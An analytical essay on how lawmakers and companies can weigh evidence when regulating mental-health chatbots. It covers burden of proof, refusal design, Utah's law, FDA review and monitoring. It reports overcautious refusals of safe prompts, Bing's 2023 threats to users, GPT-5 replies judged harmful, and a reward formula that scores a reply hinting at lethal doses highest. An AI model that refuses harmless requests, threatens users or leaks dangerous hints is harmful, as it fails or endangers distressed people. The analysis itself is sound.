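A lawmaker who claims to know nothing at all about a chatbot's effects can't learn from a trial. Claiming complete ignorance means allowing every probability from 0 to 100 per cent that the chatbot is harmful. Ordinary evidence never narrows that range, because it includes certainty, which no evidence can shift, and views so close to certainty that a trial would barely shift them. To learn anything, the lawmaker has to begin by ruling out some extreme views.

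### How much evidence is enough

To use any of these rules, somebody must first judge what the evidence shows. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

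Suppose that permitting a chatbot would spare 10 people serious harm if it works and seriously hurt 10 if it doesn't. The company should permit its use if the company's confidence that it works is above 50 per cent. If a failure would hurt 90 people instead, the required confidence rises to 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 90 per cent. The same reasoning can lower the standard of evidence for a restriction. Refusing to tell a man who may be suicidal which doses are lethal does him very little harm if he is not in danger, so even weak evidence of danger justifies the refusal.

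Conventional statistical methods don't account for these differences. Manski notes that researchers running medical trials usually accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference between two treatments and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a real one, however much harm either mistake would do to patients. He prefers to multiply the chance of each mistake by the harm it would do. Isakov and colleagues made a related calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using American data on the burden of disease to estimate the relative harm of the two errors.

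One objection is that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answers that reporting a probability already means accepting a claim about how strong the evidence is. Douglas's more practical answer, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that scientists make many judgements before anyone else sees the results.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of rats that had received dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at different times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third review, which the paper industry requested, used seven pathologists, who settled disagreements by majority vote. The state of Maine then relaxed its limits. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer makes overregulation more likely, and counting none makes underregulation more likely.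 Douglas concludes that pathologists have to consider which mistake would be worse.

Studies of chatbots contain many borderline cases like these slides, since even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed. If researchers count every disputed reply as unsafe, a chatbot will look more dangerous than if they count only the replies that all raters judged unsafe. Douglas's argument doesn't settle which count to use, but researchers could publish both so readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

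### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, and by custom that is the side proposing something new. Manski (2009) notes that policymakers usually keep the existing treatment unless there is considerable evidence for the innovation, but he finds "no intrinsic reason" to weigh the mistake of adopting a worse treatment so differently from the mistake of rejecting a better one. The custom is also hard to apply here because people disagree about whether the chatbot or the ban is the innovation.

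Access to information is a better reason for assigning the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that when damage may be irreversible and the party threatening it holds most of the information, that party should have to show that the threat is not real. The paper applies this to AI developers and argues that nobody should authorise an AI product for sale until its potential adverse effects are fully understood.

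That standard may suit the existential threats the paper discusses. It is too strict for a chatbot that supports distressed people, because nobody fully understands the effects of psychotherapy or antidepressants either, and delaying help also harms people. But the point about information holds, since OpenAI has the conversations, while a bereaved family can usually search only one phone.

For the same reason, one can demand only limited evidence from the company, which knows what its chatbot wrote but not what happened to people who closed the window after a refusal. A state that bans a service can more easily find out, since it can examine hospital and death records. It seems fair to ask each side for the evidence it can produce.

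A burden of proof also has to keep out bad products without driving out good ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies how to design such rules when companies know more about their models than the regulator does. It proves that a rule can do both when the possible results from non-compliant products form a credal set, which roughly means that any mixture of two failing patterns also counts as failing. Otherwise, a compliant product's results could look like a mixture of two failing patterns, and a rule that made failure unprofitable would drive that product out too. The practical lesson for legislators is that a test honest companies can't reliably pass leaves users with less help and may not make them safer.

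*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against letting companies benefit from missing evidence. If lawmakers act only on evidence that already exists, a company has good reason not to collect any. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.

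Casper and colleagues also quote the opposing view, held by Bommasani and others, that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence. The two views are fairly compatible, because a duty to collect and disclose data commits a government to little and can come first, while a ban commits it to much more. Casper and colleagues worry mostly about harms that are hard to measure, but in mental-health support, the benefits lost to restrictions are at least as hard to measure.

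### Tests of even-handedness

Since no rule is neutral, one way to judge whether an argument is fair is to check that it uses the same standard of proof for benefit and harm. It is inconsistent to dismiss the 30 Replika users because there was no comparison group and then treat 33 lawsuits as a measure of how often chatbots cause deaths, or to dismiss the lawsuits as anecdotes and then count the Replika users as lives saved.

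Treating missing evidence as proof for only one side is also unfair. No trial has shown that chatbots prevent or cause suicides, mainly because the trials were too small to detect either effect. Douglas describes the same mistake with dioxins. The rat study had 50 animals at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats, so a dose that seemed safe might still have caused some cancers.

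If 300 people use a chatbot in a trial and none has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is 1,000 events per 100,000 users, or 50 times the worst figure in the invented case. A company that advertises such a trial as proof of safety is claiming far too much. A critic is right to say that the same trial hasn't shown that the chatbot helps, but can't infer that it doesn't help.

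A fair argument also names a finding that would change its conclusion, because someone who can't name one isn't really arguing from the evidence. In the invented case, both expected value and minimax regret would switch to restriction if research showed that permission could avert at most 20 events, or that it could cause more than 29. A supporter of the Illinois ban might agree to drop their support if people with access to a tested chatbot had fewer emergencies than similar people without one. A defender of companion chatbots for teenagers might concede if those who lost access were doing better a year later.

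### When unequal standards are defensible

Irreversible harm is the most common reason for demanding more proof from one side than the other. It justifies treating a possible death differently from a possible bad evening, which a person can recover from. But it doesn't help us choose between a death a chatbot causes and one it would have prevented, since both are permanent.

Some policies are also harder to undo than others. Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot for 13-year-olds and learns after two years that it harms them. By then many will be attached to it, and taking it away may hurt them again. If the company had waited, it could still have launched the product later, though users would have missed two years' benefit. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before launching such a product, but a weaker reason to remove a chatbot that people already rely on, because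 removing it may also do damage that the company can't reverse.

People who use unequal standards should also avoid counting the same worry twice. Suppose a legislator decides that a caused event is 1.3 times as bad as an averted one. In the invented case, permitting the conversations still comes out ahead, at 15 − (1.3 × 10.5), or about +1.4. If the legislator also uses a cautious estimate of the benefit, say 10 events averted where the average is 15, the result drops to about −3.7. The result is now negative because the legislator has chosen to doubt the benefit more than the harm, and that choice needs a separate reason.

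## Rules and designs that could lower both risks

The invented company had only two policies to choose from, but a better design might avoid the tradeoff between them. Graham and Wiener call an option risk-superior if it lowers the target risk without raising another. Moving children to the back seat of a car is an example, because it keeps them away from the passenger airbag without reducing protection for the adults in front. Having a medical chatbot ask about symptoms before it answers may be another example.

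Few proposals for distressed users clearly meet that definition. Most of the evidence for them is about what a chatbot writes, with very little about what happens to the people who read it.

### Withholding the details and staying in the conversation

A model trained either to comply or to refuse has to guess what the user intends. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable details, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the next stage, other models score each of its replies from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. Helpfulness includes support for the user's underlying wellbeing, even when the reply doesn't do what the user asked. The reward is the product of the two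 scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a man who has said he wants to die asks how much of his medicine would kill him. The scores here are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines and says nothing else | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines, asks what has happened and helps him ring someone | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Does the same, but hints at part of the answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

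Multiplying the scores gives the dangerous answer zero and the bare refusal close to zero, as intended. But the reply with a hint scores highest, because its extra helpfulness outweighs a small lapse in safety. A company that used this formula for suicidal users would have to score any such hint close to zero.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers compared their replies to requests about illegal behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30 per cent. They judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal model's. Automated grading found that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies to plainly malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think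 these extra failures were probably minor.

That is close to risk-superior, but the test prompts covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information, not self-harm. OpenAI's policy on crime also requires the model to disengage from anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, which would be a bad rule for someone who intends to harm themselves.

OpenAI has since applied the approach to suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations on these subjects improved by 50 per cent. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

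Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The group judged 53 per cent of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43 per cent of GPT-4o's. Clinicians working with OpenAI had found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two tests used different prompts and standards, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

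The campaigners also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue 99 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o. This is harder to interpret, because a lonely man may need an offer to keep talking, but it is dangerous to offer to refine a starvation diet.

### Better refusals

When a chatbot does refuse, its refusal can still be worded well. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) designed refusals based on methods such as psychological first aid. Each refusal offers support, suggests a small step the person can take to calm down, refers them to outside help and closes hopefully. The researchers instructed Qwen 3.5, an open model, to refuse in this way and tested it on 500 prompts about suicide, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. The overall quality score rose from 72 to 92 out of 100, and the share of replies that mentioned outside help rose from 65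 to 95 per cent.

Another AI model gave these scores, and it agreed only moderately with two human raters on a sample of 50 replies. The scoring also rewarded refusals and referrals, which the instructions had asked for. The result shows that the tested model followed its instructions, but not that anyone felt less rejected or called for help.

On a separate set of 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, the instructions raised the refusal rate from 13 to 24 per cent. On 200 similar but unsafe prompts, it rose from 59 to 79 per cent. *PsychoSafe* may therefore make each refusal kinder but deny help to more people who ask for something safe.

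A second version, which the researchers trained on the replies themselves, refused fewer harmless prompts. But it often replied with a crisis template, and sometimes treated a victim or witness of violence as the person planning it. Barmina and colleagues warn that such refusals could give false reassurance, or lead people to trust a system without clinical validation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another way to keep refusals while adding explanations and safer alternatives.

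### The chatbot as a community helper

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots should do more than refuse well. They adapt six principles from the work of community helpers, such as teachers or religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them with care.

| Principle | What the chatbot would do |
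|---|---|
| Investigate warning signs | Ask directly about the danger and respond in proportion |
| Engage and connect | Stay supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging over-reliance |
| Facilitate referral | Work out with the user which next steps are feasible and culturally familiar |
| Provide initial support | Offer to write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line |
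| Reduce stigma | Discuss difficult subjects openly while steering towards safety |
| Acknowledge limitations | Explain its privacy practices and say that trained people are more reliable |

A chatbot could lower both risks by, for example, helping the user rehearse a call, which helps them now and makes human help easier to reach. It would also recommend emergency care when someone needs it, even if they object. Nepal and colleagues found that many chatbots instead dropped the subject after one refusal, while others repeated a referral without asking what was stopping the user.

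The proposal is an opinion piece, and nobody has tested the whole model in a trial. Ten of its fourteen authors also worked on Ajmani and colleagues' study of people who used AI in a crisis, so the proposal isn't independent support for that study's idea of a chatbot as a bridge to other people.

Kaveladze and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour for developers who can show that their product follows agreed guidelines for crisis support. This could make companies less likely to refuse help for fear of lawsuits. But it could also leave a bereaved family without a claim if a chatbot followed the guidelines and still did harm, which would be a serious loss while nobody knows whether the guidelines work.

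Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, would benefit from such protection. Microsoft Research supported the work, and seven of the authors were Microsoft employees during at least part of it. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The authors disclose these ties. The ties don't refute the argument for better crisis replies, but they are a good reason for someone else to write the conditions of the safe harbour.

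### Whether warmth deepens reliance

The main objection to all three designs is that people may find it harder to stop using a kinder chatbot. If it calms a man at one in the morning and never judges him, he may go back the next night instead of ringing his sister. Each conversation could help him while the habit keeps him from human care. Kaveladze and colleagues accept that chatbots might encourage over-reliance, but telling a chatbot to avoid this doesn't explain how to do it.

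OpenAI has tried to train ChatGPT to respond better to users who rely on it emotionally. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the model's score on a test of replies to such users rose from 0.51 in August 2025 to 0.98 in October. In the company's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. Even repeated replies like this may not lead a user to contact anyone.

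The trial in which people gave up AI assistants and became slightly less lonely makes the objection plausible, but it didn't compare warm chatbots with neutral ones. A company could make that comparison by randomly assigning consenting adults to one or the other. Within each group, it could randomly assign people to receive either one referral or repeated encouragement to contact someone. If the warm chatbot with repeated encouragement led to as much human contact after three months as the neutral one, the objection would be much weaker.

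### Utah's conditions

Legislators can also regulate chatbots without banning them. Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), has allowed mental-health chatbots on conditions since May 2025. It covers generative systems that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition. The reasonable-person test might bring some general-purpose chatbots under the law. The law does not cover scripted tools such as guided meditations.

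Suppliers may not sell users' health information or messages, and may share them only in limited cases. They may not use those messages to choose which products to advertise, except for the chatbot itself. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

These duties lower the risks of deception and exploitation with almost no downside for users. They do little about bad replies in a crisis. The law addresses those through an incentive. A supplier that files a safety policy with the state and follows it has a defence against charges of unlawful or unprofessional practice under the state's licensing law. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company responds to immediate danger, and how it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

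This safe harbour is much narrower than the one Kaveladze and colleagues seem to have in mind, because it offers no defence when a family sues over a death. The required testing is also strict, because it must ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. A chatbot slightly riskier than a therapist but much safer than no help would fail.

In The Star's *When AI therapy helps*, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute calls Utah's law the "gold standard" and argues that bans hurt rural and uninsured people most. Barkley relies mainly on personal experience with AI therapy apps. A fair test would compare Utah with states that have bans on how many products stay on sale and how their users fare.

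### Separate rules for minors

Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and say that younger children need stricter safeguards and less freedom to decide for themselves. They don't set a cutoff age. Stricter rules for children lower the risk to users who can't understand what a chatbot is, but may cut off from help a child who has told nobody else about their problems.

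Limits could apply to specific functions instead of the whole product. A company could remove romantic role play for a 13-year-old but still let the chatbot answer when the child writes about self-harm, find out whether they are safe and help them work out how to tell an adult. That would remove less help than a full age gate. This approach is untested, however, and the child may have no adult they can safely tell.

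### Approval of purpose-built tools

Regulators could approve therapy chatbots individually, as they do medicines. This lowers the risk that an ineffective or harmful product reaches patients, but it delays good ones. It may also favour untested products. According to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A companion app can therefore avoid review by offering to "calm anxiety" without claiming to treat a disorder.

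According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, the FDA had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI by September 2026, but none was a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. The agency had cleared narrower software, such as Motivista for some symptoms of schizophrenia, which isn't a conversational AI.

The rules for generative AI are unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, asking how to assess them before and after sale. The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Under that scheme, software that talks to a suicidal patient on its own should need stronger evidence than software that drafts a therapist's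 notes. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI companies, supports the scheme but warns that calibrating it badly in either direction could delay patients' access.

The agency is also piloting a faster route that exempts selected devices from some pre-sale requirements while their makers collect data on real patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) lists two mental-health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, among the four participants. It also reports critics' complaint that companies largely define their own safety limits. The pilot could reduce the harm from delay, but patients could be harmed by faults that the data reveal too late.

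### Independent monitoring of conversations

An outside monitor might let a chatbot keep talking when its maker would otherwise have it refuse. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a program called ASTRA on 100 therapy conversations that clinicians invented. ASTRA reads a whole conversation and checks both the user's and the chatbot's messages for problems. It detected every case in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm, including subtle ones. But it missed about a quarter of the cases in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts, which are the most important failures for an independent monitor to catch.

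ASTRA raised no false alarms about users' self-harm, but it was tested on so few conversations that its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 5 per cent. That would mean 50,000 false alarms in every million conversations in which users show no sign of self-harm. ASTRA runs on an OpenAI model, so it may share some weaknesses with the chatbots it checks. The researchers also had to replace that model's standard content filter, which is also a safeguard, so that ASTRA could process material about suicide.

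Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans, who often misunderstood their privacy protections. Some believed, for example, that the health-privacy law covering therapists also protected what they told a chatbot. People who learn that someone else may read their words could stop confiding, especially if they fear a visit from the police. Auditors could reduce that fear by reading a random sample of conversations with names removed, but this wouldn't help anyone in immediate danger.

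OpenAI does some monitoring itself through ChatGPT's safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes could stop a user from spreading questions over several conversations to get dangerous details. But a mistaken note could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone who is well. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

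### Permission that expires

A regulator could license a chatbot for two years and let the license lapse unless the company supplies agreed evidence. This would give the company a reason to collect data that might embarrass it, and would limit how long a harmful product stays on sale. An abrupt shutdown when the license expires could hurt people who depend on the product, so the regulator could close it to new users first and give existing users several months to find other help.

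Small companies might fail because they can't afford a study, even if their product works. Public funding or shared trials would reduce that problem. A ban could also expire unless the state shows what happened to the people who lost access. The FDA pilot offers early access in exchange for data, but nothing in its published description shows that a company automatically loses permission if it provides none.

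### Rolling out a restriction in stages

A company or government that has already decided on a restriction can measure its effects by introducing it gradually. Suppose a company plans to cap emotional conversations at an hour a day. It could divide a country into 20 regions and apply the cap to two more each month, chosen at random. Each month it would compare the regions that have the cap with those that don't yet. A celebrity's death or a hard winter would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the result than if the company compared the whole country before and after the cap.

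Assigning whole regions also lets the company use hospital and death records without linking them to anyone's chats. Some users will switch to another company's chatbot, and the comparison should include them because a permanent cap would also lead some users to switch. The company should stop early if the results show clear harm, and it shouldn't experiment with safeguards such as withholding information about lethal doses.

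Even a huge rollout could miss an effect on deaths. Suppose 50 million users have the cap for a year and 50 million don't, and each group would normally have 4,500 suicides, about the world rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, the study would need a gap of roughly:

2.8 × √(4,500 + 4,500) ≈ 266 deaths

That is about 6 per cent of 4,500, before allowing for differences between regions. If emergency visits for self-harm were 15 times as common, a study could detect a difference of about 1.5 per cent by the same calculation. Researchers should therefore record deaths but not rely on them alone.

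### Whether American states already provide the test

State laws differ enough for a rough comparison. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state with a ban to the change in a similar state without one. In an invented example, emergency visits for self-harm in Illinois fall from 200 to 196 per 100,000 people after the ban, while a neighbour's fall from 180 to 170. The rate fell by 4 in Illinois and by 10 in its neighbour, so the ban appears to have led to 6 more visits per 100,000 people than there would have been without it. This estimate is right only if the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

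In a comparison of only a handful of states, one new crisis centre could account for the whole difference. The effect on a state's total would also be very small, because the Illinois act leaves ChatGPT available. If 1 per cent of residents, at average risk to begin with, lost a product they would have used, and this raised their risk by 10 per cent, the state's total would rise by only about 0.1 per cent.

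State comparisons are better suited to measuring what companies do. Researchers could record which companies withdrew therapy chatbots from Illinois and which filed a policy in Utah, and test whether the same chatbot refuses more often in one state than another. If its replies are identical in both states, its behaviour is unlikely to explain a difference in suicides.

### What to record

A study should decide in advance which outcomes would count for and against the restriction, and record both.

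| Outcome | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Suicides, self-harm and emergency visits | Death and hospital records |
| Distress the next morning and three months later | Short surveys of consenting users |
| Contact with friends, therapists and crisis lines | Surveys, insurance records and crisis-line records |
| Switching to another chatbot | Surveys |
| Reliance, such as time spent and difficulty stopping | Usage data and surveys |
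| False alarms, unwanted police visits and privacy breaches | Company, police and regulators' records |

People whom the chatbot refuses to help are the hardest to follow up, because many will close the window and never answer a survey. When users sign up, a company could ask for their consent to be contacted and to have their records checked. It could then contact them a day and a week after a refusal to find out whether they reached anyone, tried another chatbot or did nothing. Those in the worst state may still not reply, so an independent research body should also check hospital and death records for everyone who agreed.

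The company would also need a comparison group. It could randomly assign consenting adults whose messages don't suggest immediate danger to receive either its usual refusal or a reply that withholds the same details but continues the conversation. If the second group contacted other people just as often and had no more emergencies than the first, the study would have found no evidence that the refusal protected anyone.
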